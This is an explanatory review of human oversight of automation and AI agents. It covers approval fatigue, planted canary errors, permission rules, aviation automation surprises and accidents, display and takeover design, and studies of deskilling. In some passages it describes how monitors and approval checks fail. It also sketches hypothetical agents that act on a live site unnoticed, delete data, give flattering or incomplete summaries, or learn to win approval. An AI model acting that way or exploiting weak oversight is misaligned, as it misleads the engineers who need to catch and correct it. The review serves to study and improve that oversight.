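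The experiments with programmers and testers support the third and fourth steps fairly well. The sixth step is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop and infer from research showing that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them. They don't show that training on approvals has had this effect on any agent.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people can assess the documents a search engine returns at leisure, but have to decide whether to authorise an agent's action in the middle of a plan. Dissanayake's findings partly support both sides. Programmers caught nearly twice as many defects after seeing their results, but remained just as confident when they were wrong. Users of real agents seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them which harmful actions they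 have approved.

Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and logs help but won't solve the problem, because people seldom read them closely and can be misled by them. A display also can't relieve the fatigue of someone who has been approving commands for six hours. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also propose measures for employers, such as compulsory breaks, shifts, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't profit from approving the output.

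One of their proposals, the canary, is a known error that an organisation plants in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. Canaries would let the organisation measure the reviewer's hit rate, which is usually missing, and combine it with a count of needless rejections to calculate the reviewer's sensitivity. They would also make errors less rare. Adding 80 canaries to the 1,000 actions would reduce the number of good actions for each harmful one from 49 to about 10, so suspicion would more often be justified. The drawbacks are extra work and a kind of workplace surveillance, and an employer could easily turn the scores into a performance target.

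### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy for fatigue is to reduce the number of prompts, but how much this helps depends on which prompts remain. Suppose an automated filter with the error rates of Anthropic's fast stage screens the 1,000 actions and passes on only those it flags. The person then sees about 83 good actions and 19 harmful ones. With a sensitivity of 1, they could catch 16 of the harmful actions while needlessly rejecting 42 good ones, half of those they see. Reviewing all 1,000 actions unaided, the same person caught 11 harmful actions and needlessly rejected 196 good ones.

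The example is optimistic because it assumes that people can judge flagged actions as easily as any others. A harmless action that trips a filter probably looks dangerous to people too. Still, the arrangement has people check where there are problems to find. In Anthropic's test, people added very little by checking commands that auto mode had already allowed.

The one direct comparison of limits set in advance with prompts is discouraging for the limits, which seem better because people can think about them calmly and only once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some approved every action individually, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules of "allow",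 "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was working. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, users approved 133 when prompted.

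Yan's three designs differed in several ways, so the lower protection can't be attributed to the rules alone. But fewer prompts clearly did not make people careful enough about those that remained. The automated reviewer also blocked slightly less than people who were asked to approve each action, whereas Anthropic found the opposite. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, while Anthropic's testers might have seen more than 50 about computer commands.

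Limits set in advance work best when they are firm. A "never" rule holds however tired the user is, and Anthropic has made some actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside, impossible to approve in auto mode. Broad permissions weaken that protection. Nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules permitted practically any code. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also want people to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action, so that the agent doesn't propose a variant of the same idea.

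Woods's preferred remedy was to treat the machine's output as evidence, but approval prompts often give the user little evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt typically shows a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, running a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves all the code inside.

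People who get better evidence about an AI agent's work don't always judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers redesigned a web-browsing agent's report to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants in the final study found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the paper's studies, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, and summaries that emphasised the process made this worse.

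Woods reports that a machine's output also quickly loses value as evidence when the machine is biased, even if it is good at telling the cases apart. If an agent describes every action as safe and necessary, its descriptions don't help the reviewer identify the harmful ones.

Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's answer protects them from anchoring on it and gives them something to compare it with. The intensive-care doctors worked this way. Woods objected that this duplicates work, and that two decision makers who solve a problem in the same way are redundant rather than diverse. A doctor who reads the same misleading chart as the machine may make the same mistake. The method is also far too slow for checking hundreds of computer commands. It suits a small number of important decisions by people who could make them unaided, and the doctors' results are encouraging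 for that use.

### Keeping prompts for what can't be undone

Asking a person to approve a machine's action is most justified when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose a needless pause wastes five minutes of an engineer's time. If a bad edit would take 30 minutes to repair, pausing is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 5 ÷ 35, or about 14%. If a bad deletion would lose 200 hours of work, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5 ÷ 12,005, or about 1 in 2,400. People also get a second chance to check a reversible action, because they can notice the damage later and undo it.

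Irreversible actions are usually few. An agent moving a shop's database might take 1,000 actions, of which ten can't be undone, such as wiping the old server. Reviewing all 1,000 for ten seconds each would take the engineer nearly three hours, while reviewing only those ten for two minutes each would take 20 minutes. The engineer would spend 12 times as long on each irreversible action, without first clicking through hundreds of harmless prompts.

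Many developers and researchers now favor human review of selected actions over review of every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes per-action oversight as "already showing strain" and lists flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives. It also cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Microsoft's web-browsing agent asks for approval before an irreversible step, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

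Somebody has to decide which actions count as irreversible, and an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy will get this wrong. It is safer to treat an action as irreversible unless the system holds a tested backup or another proven way to undo it. The approval prompt also has to state the consequence, such as "this deletes the only copy of 40,000 customer records", because Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Even rare, well-written prompts will sometimes fail, so the automated check should stay in place behind them.

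## What people need to see to monitor automation

An engineer who approves only the ten irreversible actions in an agent's 1,000-action job has to monitor the agent to keep track of the other 990. Airline pilots have had a similar task since automation spread through flight decks in the 1980s. Researchers found that a crew could lose track of what the autopilot was doing even when all the relevant data was on the screen.

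### How an automation surprise develops

*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) uses the term "automation surprise" for situations in which an aircraft's automatic flight system does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how such a surprise develops.

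Suppose an airliner is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute, and the pilots have set the autopilot to level off at 10,000 feet.

1. *The machine changes state.* At 9,000 feet a pilot adjusts the rate of climb. On this aircraft, the adjustment also puts the autopilot into a mode that ignores the target altitude. This is an indirect mode change, because the pilots did not ask for it.
2. *The display shows the change poorly.* A few letters change on a crowded screen.
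3. *The pilots' picture falls behind.* They still expect to level off at 10,000 feet, so they have no reason to study the letters.
4. *The mismatch appears in the result.* The aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet, and the pilots notice at 10,300.

The display had shown the correct mode for 52 seconds by then. If another aircraft is flying at 11,000 feet, the pilots have 28 seconds to act before they reach its altitude. Woods and Sarter report that crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, and that in some accidents they discovered it too late.

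The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An AI agent on a long task meets the first condition by design.

Surprises are much more common than accidents. Woods and Sarter saw a variety of these problems in full simulations, but in ordinary flying the problems appeared occasionally and mostly did no harm. Crews and training departments prevent most of the damage by working around the automation, for example by writing recipes for awkward features or telling pilots not to use them. One comment from training managers was that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off." A display can therefore be poor even when the safety record is good, since skilled people are making up for its flaws.

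People find automation hardest to monitor in an emergency. The more serious the problem and the faster events move, the more information they have to gather and exchange. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. An interface that is only awkward on a routine flight takes up time and attention that the crew can't spare in an emergency.

### When every part works

In the climb example, the autopilot worked as its designers intended, but the pilots wanted it to do something else. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) draws on a classification by Skraaning and colleagues that separates such cases from ordinary faults. An elementary failure is a component that stops working, such as a failed sensor. A systemic failure comes from the interaction of several components, as when one bad reading spreads from system to system. In a breakdown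 of human-automation interaction, the machine doesn't behave as people expect because its design doesn't adequately account for what they can do. Another category covers slips and misconceptions by people and organisations.

One accident can involve several of these. On the Lion Air flight, a sensor gave false readings, which is an elementary failure, but MCAS responded to them as designed.

A machine can report only the faults it tests for. A warning light can come on when a sensor dies, but an autopilot in the wrong mode passes all its own tests, so no light comes on. The same is true of the literal-minded machines in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*. People can catch such an error only by comparing the machine's goal with what the situation requires, so the display has to show that goal as well as whether the machine's parts are working.

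Designers have often blamed users for problems with automation. Some told Woods and Sarter that their system had "performed as designed", or that the crew had behaved erratically. Woods and Sarter answer with the example of a mode error, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The error requires both that the person has lost track of the mode and that the machine treats the same command differently in each mode. Woods and Sarter don't want to shift the blame to designers either, because designers work under pressures such as cost and compatibility with older aircraft.

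Some designs make this confusion more likely. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that Leveson and colleagues identified several common flaws, including indirect mode changes, poor feedback, displays that people misinterpret, and behavior that is the same in all but one or two modes. A person can use a machine with this last flaw for months without encountering an exception.

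### Eighteen flights

An airliner has many automatic systems, and one can hide or worsen a fault in another. Rayo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*, a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Focusing on the automation, they traced how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed and ended in each event. Woods (2025) summarises the results in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

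Automation sometimes constrained, counteracted or overruled pilots who were trying to recover from a worsening situation, much as MCAS did to the Lion Air crew.

Automation can hide another system's fault by compensating for it, while the aircraft moves into an unusual state that is harder to recover from. If an engine slowly loses power, for example, the autopilot can keep the aircraft straight by steering against the pull. The heading stays correct, so the pilots may see nothing wrong until the autopilot can't steer any further.

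Systems meant to catch faults could also fail. A missed alert could delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis, and a false one could prompt the wrong action. Many alerts sounding together could hide the one cue that would have explained the rest.

Some of the worst confusion came from connections that the crew could not see. A faulty sensor might feed both an instrument and the autopilot, so backups that looked independent could fail together. Pilots who compare two instruments may be checking readings from the same sensor. Woods sees similar hidden connections in computing. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted critical services for many organisations that seemed unconnected to the original fault.

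Crews could also be unsure which person or system had authority over each function, because changes in authority were hidden or poorly shown. Time was short, partly because misbehaving automation can speed up events.

All 18 flights had gone wrong in some way, so the re-analysis can identify how automation contributes to problems but not how often it does. Flights on which automation prevented problems would not be among them. Crews played a central part in resolving the automation's misbehaviour, which is a reason to keep people well informed. They did this by reconfiguring the systems, which means changing what is switched on and what each system controls.

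The study also identified a new demand on people, who increasingly monitor automation that monitors other automation. A programmer who relies on Claude Code's auto mode is in this position, because one AI system, the agent, acts and another checks its actions. If the checker flags nothing, the agent may be working well, or the checker may have missed something or stopped running. The programmer needs to see whether the checker is running, what it has examined and what it could not assess.

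### What a display has to show

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) writes that a crew should ideally understand the automation's state, its current targets, its limitations in reaching them, whether it is nearing an operational boundary, whether its data is valid, and how to intervene. Woods and Sarter's work adds what the automation will do next.

The table applies the list to the climbing airliner just after the mode change, and to an AI agent cutting an online shop's prices by 10% for a sale.

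| What to show | Climbing airliner | AI agent changing prices |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Climbing at a fixed rate | Changing prices on the preview site, which customers can't see |
| Current goal | No altitude set for levelling off | 10% off 4,000 products |
| Nearness to limits | 1,000 feet below the highest altitude air traffic control has allowed | Some prices within 1% of the shop's minimum |
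| Validity of the data | Both altimeters agree | Price list dates from yesterday |
| What comes next | Will pass 10,000 feet in 40 seconds | Change 2,000 more prices, then delete the price history |
| How to intervene | Select "altitude hold" | Pause, skip a product, or restore the old prices |

Mumaw also wants broader checks on whether the automation's behaviour is reasonable in the circumstances. In the shop, such a check might flag a laptop priced at $9, even if the agent had followed its instructions.

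People may not take all this in even when it is on a screen. Woods and Sarter distinguish availability, which means only that data is present somewhere, from observability, which depends on how much mental work people must do to extract the data's meaning. The autopilot's mode letters were available, but one pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Woods and Sarter found that telling pilots to look harder was generally ineffective, and they expected little from minor improvements to the letters.

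They wanted displays that emphasise changes, show what should happen next and when, and let pilots spot something abnormal at a glance. Their example was the moving map, which shows the aircraft's position together with its planned route, so a pilot can see a wrong turn coming without reading and combining several numbers. They thought an equivalent for climbs and descents would be much harder to design because it has to deal with three dimensions of space and time.

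How close automation is to its limits is also difficult to show well. When a pilot has to push harder and harder to keep an aircraft level, a colleague can see the effort or hear about it, but an autopilot can do the same work silently. Woods and Sarter therefore wanted a display to indicate when automation is having trouble, taking extreme action, or competing with another system or a pilot for the same control surface.

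Showing people how to intervene helps only if the design gives them useful ways to do it. In many systems, the only option is to switch the machine off and take over. The machine can't use what the person knows while it runs, and a person who takes over has to do the whole job without the machine's help, often while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter report that this arrangement worked poorly in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation. The engineer in the shop needs to be able to exclude one product or change the discount while the agent carries on with the rest.

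### "What's next" diagrams

For the future part of the list, Woods proposes a "what's next" diagram, which shows what each machine in a group will do next, given the other events and activities under way. It combines a drawing with a method of computing those next steps. The view can start with one machine and work outwards, or cover a whole region of activity, and its time span can change with the situation.

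MCAS is a simple case to work through, because it followed a fixed rule. During one of the five-second pauses between its commands, a diagram could have shown the Lion Air crew something like this:

| Now | Next | Reason | To prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS inactive | Nose down in 5 seconds | Left sensor reads too steep an angle | Use the cutoff switches |

The forecast would have been correct even though the sensor was wrong, because MCAS was about to act on the same false reading. If the reason had also been shown, the pilots could have compared it with their other instruments. The last column would also have linked the repeated dives to the switches.

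Designing the right diagram is easy after an accident. Before the crash, someone at Boeing would have had to decide that MCAS was important enough to display, but the company had left it out of even the manuals. The pilots were also busy and might have missed one more message. Woods says that people have built custom examples of these diagrams but that general tools for producing them at scale do not yet exist.

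### Following an AI agent

An AI agent's next step is harder to predict than an autopilot's. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary on teams of people and agents, attributes this to three kinds of uncertainty. The agent works out its path as it goes, so nobody can know the full path in advance. Its explanations and summaries can be fluent and coherent with little evidence behind them. And the agent can change between jobs, through a new model, instructions, tools or memory, sometimes without the user's knowledge. What a supervisor has learned about the agent's behavior may therefore be out of date.

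Four kinds of display might help a supervisor follow an agent's work. A log is the software's record of each action. A summary is the agent's own account of what it has done. A chain of reasoning is the text a model produces while working out what to do. A forecast is a short list of the agent's next steps.

Suppose the engineer has told the agent to cut the shop's prices only on the preview site, and the job takes two hours. Halfway through, the agent's login expires. It signs in again, but the new session opens on the live site by default, so the remaining 2,000 price cuts take effect for customers immediately. The agent doesn't detect the switch. It also plans to finish by deleting the shop's price history, which it treats as clutter.

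| Display | The accidental switch to the live site | The planned deletion | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of 600 actions | Visible as a changed address in one entry | Visible only once it has happened | 50 minutes, at 5 seconds an entry |
| Summary of 150 words | Missing, because the agent doesn't know about it | Perhaps mentioned at the end as "cleaned up old data" | Under a minute |
| Reasoning of 30,000 words | Hidden behind a remark such as "I need to sign in again" | Visible beforehand, if the engineer reaches that passage in time | 2 hours, at 250 words a minute |
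| Three-line forecast every 10 minutes | Visible only if the software supplies the address | Visible beforehand, if the agent has formed the plan by then | 4 minutes, at 20 seconds a forecast |

The log is the most dependable record of what happened, which makes it useful to an investigator afterwards. It is a poor way to follow the work in progress, because the one important entry among 600 looks like the rest. Reading all of the agent's reasoning takes as long as the job itself. The reasoning may explain why the agent made a choice, but it reflects the agent's interpretation of the situation, which may be wrong even when the reasoning isn't written to mislead.

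A summary is quick to read but contains only information the agent has and selects as relevant. It also comes too late to prevent any of the agent's actions. Better summaries may not solve these problems, since a redesigned report from Microsoft's web agent hardly improved people's accuracy.

The forecast is the best of the four for preventing the deletion, because it gives the engineer a chance to object before it happens. But if the agent writes the whole forecast, it will put "change 2,000 more prices on the preview site", which is false. The software should fill in the facts it can check, including the address that the next command will reach and the permissions in use. Only the agent can supply its plan and reasons. A good forecast also separates the next command, which is nearly certain, from later steps that the agent may revise.

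Lou and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person's expectations about what will happen next match the agent's. An engineer could do this roughly by writing down the next three steps they expect before looking at the forecast. A large difference would be a useful warning, but the two can also match and both be wrong. In the shop, for example, the engineer and the agent both wrongly expect the next price cut to reach the preview site. Lou and colleagues similarly argue that people and agents can share an understanding of the work while people lose real oversight of it. They offer an argument and a research agenda but don't test the idea in an experiment.

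### When more information makes monitoring worse

Every item in these tables gives people more to read, and they may monitor worse as the displays multiply. Computer Weekly's *Why network automation is creating an observability paradox* describes this problem in companies that automate their computer networks. These companies have more data than ever, but also too many dashboards and AI-generated insights that often contradict one another. The volume has grown faster than their ability to handle it. The article is trade journalism, not a controlled comparison, but Rayo's finding about alert overload is consistent with it.

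In 1998, Woods and Sarter opposed adding a new alarm or indicator after each incident, because these accumulate until the flight crew can't pick out what matters. For example, a sound that plays whenever the automation adjusts the tail would play constantly on normal flights and distract the crew in an emergency. Alarms set to a fixed threshold often go off too early or too late.

They answered that feedback must guide attention. A display should become harder to ignore in stages as a problem grows, and take account of what else the crew is doing. Designers should also work on related problems together, so that one integrated display replaces separate warnings. The moving map does this well by making a wrong turn stand out without an alarm.

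The same approach would suit the agent in the shop. For most of the two hours, the engineer might see a single line with the site, the number of prices changed and the next step. When the address changed from the preview site to the live one, the software would pause the agent and show only that change. The engineer could still open the full log. This display contains far less than the log, but the engineer would be much more likely to catch the mistake with it.

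A display can guide attention only if someone decides in advance which changes deserve it, so it may draw attention away from problems the designer did not think of. Woods and Sarter's test for observability covers such problems, because a display passes only if it helps people notice more than they were looking for or expecting. A developer could apply the test by planting a fault that the display was not designed to highlight, such as a price list in the wrong currency, and counting how many supervisors notice it.

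## Taking over when automation fails

A supervisor who notices that an agent is using a price list in the wrong currency still has to stop the agent, or take over and finish the job. In a takeover, control passes from a machine to a person during the work. Takeovers usually happen after something has gone wrong, and automation tends to leave people badly prepared for them.

### The ironies of automation

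The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and flight decks. A designer who considers people unreliable will automate as much as possible. People then keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which includes the hardest cases. They also become less able to handle those cases, for several reasons:

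- *They lose practice.* A skilled operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an unskilled one overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of watching a machine, a skilled operator may have become an unskilled one. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction.
- *They don't know the current state.* Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that preparation.
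- *They can't keep watching.* Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms have to do this job instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail.
- *They have to check a better decision maker.* A company installs a computer because it decides faster and more accurately than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it decides correctly.

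A person taking over therefore needs more skill than usual but has less. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills learned from manual operation, which later generations would not have.

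Operators may see the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### A takeover in seconds

A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, regain an understanding of the situation, choose a response and carry it out before the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose the agent moving the online shop's database starts overwriting good addresses with blank ones. In 90 seconds, the shop's only backup will update from the live database, and the good addresses will be lost.

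| Step | Time needed | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Understand the problem and choose a response | 120 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Stop the agent | 10 seconds | 160 seconds |

The engineer stops the agent 70 seconds too late. The engineer has full authority over the agent and a working stop button, but no control over whether the addresses are lost. A louder alarm would not be enough, because the other steps take 130 seconds even if the engineer notices the problem immediately.

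Other changes help more:

| Change | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Software tests the next batch and raises the alert 80 seconds before the first bad address is written | The engineer has 170 seconds and finishes with 10 to spare |
| Undo period | The backup keeps its previous copy for an hour | The engineer can restore every address |
| Staged rollout | The agent changes 400 of the 40,000 records, then waits ten minutes | The shop loses at most 400 addresses |
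| Pausing first | The engineer pauses the agent before investigating | The damage stops after 40 seconds, before the backup runs |

The undo period is the most forgiving of these because it hardly depends on how fast the engineer is. With the earlier warning, an engineer who needed 15 more seconds to understand the problem would still be too late. The staged rollout limits the loss even if nobody notices the problem in time, though it doesn't protect the first batch.

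Pausing first is the simplest change, but it works only if the agent can stop safely. Bainbridge made a similar distinction for industrial plants. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. Operators can shut it down themselves if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, operators can "buy time" with a response they have practised until it is automatic.

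### Faults that automation hides

An early warning is possible only if the fault is detectable. Automation can "camouflage" a fault, as Bainbridge put it, by compensating for it, as an autopilot does when it steers against the pull of a failing engine.

Suppose the shop's old server is slowly failing while the agent copies records from it. The agent keeps the speed at 1,000 records a minute by opening more connections, up to the server's limit of 32. It needs 4 at the start, 8 after 10 minutes, 16 after 20 and 32 after 30. During those 30 minutes, the engineer's screen shows a steady 1,000 records a minute. Then the agent has no more connections to open, and the copying stalls.

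The engineer takes over late, because the server has been failing for half an hour, and abruptly, because the automation hid the problem until it could no longer compensate. Bainbridge proposed that automation should also monitor unusual changes in the process and "fail obviously". In the shop, the screen would show the number of connections as well as the speed.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigator reconstructed the flight in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012). The Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds then disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

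| Minutes and seconds since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One copilot took the controls and soon pulled the nose up |
| 0:11 | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display recovered, with the aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 0:46 | A stall warning began to sound and continued for 54 seconds, while the copilot who was flying applied full thrust and went on pulling the nose up |
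| 1:37 | The captain returned to find the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4:23 | The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the sea |

The copilots noticed immediately that they had to take over, but they never regained a correct understanding of the situation. The screens listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but did not show that the speed measurements disagreed. Both recognised that they had lost reliable speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for this, which relies on setting the aircraft's pitch and thrust.

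The copilot who was flying also kept the aircraft rolling by moving the controls too far from side to side, much like Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator. BEA attributes his excessive nose-up inputs to surprise, made worse by a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Every speed display gave correct readings again within about a minute, but by then the copilots had flown the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold it up.

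The autopilot handed over abruptly but not late, disconnecting within seconds of the first disturbance. The automation compensated silently after the handover. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who is losing speed has to pull back more and more to stay level, and can feel the stall approaching. The A330's backup control mode removed the need for this extra effort, because the automatic trim moved the horizontal tail surface from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute as the aircraft slowed. BEA thinks the missing cue may have contributed to the copilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

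The stall warning made matters worse. The system rejected its measurements of the wing's angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning in the deepest part of the stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

Other crews had lost their speed displays in cruise without straying far from their flight path, so a successful takeover was possible. Those crews hadn't used the emergency procedure either, and nearly all who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. BEA therefore cautioned that other crews might also fail to react to the first brief stall warning.

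### Asking for help before the limit

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, published in 2018, describes how systems behave at their limits. It assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops, so every person, machine or team has limits and will eventually meet events beyond them. A brittle system fails suddenly at that point, while a system with graceful extensibility can extend what it is able to handle, usually with help from others.

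*Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) describes how software operators facing a completely new failure have to improvise and change the system while it is running. If they succeed, the people and software together have coped with something the designers never planned for. Woods (2018) stresses that the ability to recognise when a plan no longer fits, and to change it, has to exist before the surprise occurs.

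The theory treats a system as a network of units, each with some room to act. A unit has to sense when it is at risk of using up that room, and its neighbours can give it more or take some away. City fire commanders, for example, request more crews early and keep some in reserve, because crews requested only when the need is certain will arrive too late. Woods calls his ten general statements "proto-theorems", and they still need empirical testing. They are more useful for finding weaknesses in a design than for predicting when it will fail.

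The theory suggests that an AI agent should ask a person for help in at least four situations:

1. *Its room to act is running out.* At the current rate, it will use up its time, budget or connections before a person could take over.
2. *It is working harder for the same result.* For example, it needs twice as many connections as before to copy at the same speed.
3. *The evidence contradicts its picture.* The number of missing records rises when it should be falling.
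4. *Its goals conflict.* It can finish by Sunday only if it leaves out 3,000 customers.

Such a request concerns the state of the whole job, unlike an approval prompt. It should include what the agent has tried, how long the person has to respond, and what will happen if nobody does. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits.

An agent can't be relied on to recognise all these situations itself. If it mistakes a live database for a test copy, it has no reason to ask. Separate software should therefore monitor whatever it can measure, such as connections, retries and time.

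### The cost of asking too often

The number of connections to the failing server doubles every ten minutes. The engineer needs 160 seconds to take over, so the agent has to ask at least that long before the engineer must be in control.

| The agent asks when it is using | Time left before the copying stalls |
|---|---|
| 16 of 32 connections | 10 minutes |
| 24 of 32 connections | About 4 minutes |
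| 29 of 32 connections | Less than 1.5 minutes |

Asking at 16 or 24 connections leaves enough time, but asking at 29 is too late. Servers often slow down briefly and recover, though, so some requests would be needless. Suppose that in a year of similar jobs, the agent reaches 16 connections 100 times, 24 connections 20 times, and the limit of 32 only five times. Asking at 16 would cause 95 needless requests, which at 160 seconds each would take more than four hours of the engineer's time. Asking at 24 would cause 15, which would take 40 minutes.

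The larger problem with frequent requests is that people stop believing them. BEA found that on the A330, moderate turbulence could set off brief stall warnings in the backup control mode, and that these false alarms probably made the warning less credible. An engineer whose agent asks at every slowdown could likewise learn to ignore its requests, including one that matters.

In this example the best setting is 24 connections, because it is the latest one that leaves the engineer enough time. An engineer who is often away from the screen needs longer, so the agent would have to ask earlier. The agent could also show a line on the screen at 16 connections and then interrupt at 24, which would give the engineer some early notice without requiring a response each time.

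### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known study of skill loss with AI is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

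The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before and three months after the AI was introduced. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed besides the doctors' skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may therefore have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, and the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds seasonal variation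 and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. A change in patients or workload would explain why both figures were lower. Deskilling could explain it too, if the doctors had come to search less carefully and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

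Two other studies found no loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes one by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors at a single centre for three years, across more than 4,700 matched examinations. The doctors' detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among those who were already good at it. The research team included developers of the AI system.

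In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
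| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in the less experienced group. The experienced doctors' results showed no significant change either, although a fall of up to about five percentage points would fit the data. The Norwegian measure left out small polyps. If AI mainly weakens doctors' ability to spot small polyps, the Polish and Norwegian findings could both be right.

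These studies make a large and general loss of skill in colonoscopy look less likely than the Polish result did alone, but a smaller loss is still possible. For other kinds of work, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports that accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade had forgotten several routine tasks when they lost it. It also describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers took a quiz about a coding task they had just done. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. This was a failure to learn something new rather than a loss of existing skill, so it supports the concern about later generations more than the concern about people who are already experts.

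### Practice, rotation and simulation

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The usual proposals are simulation, rotation and practice without the machine.

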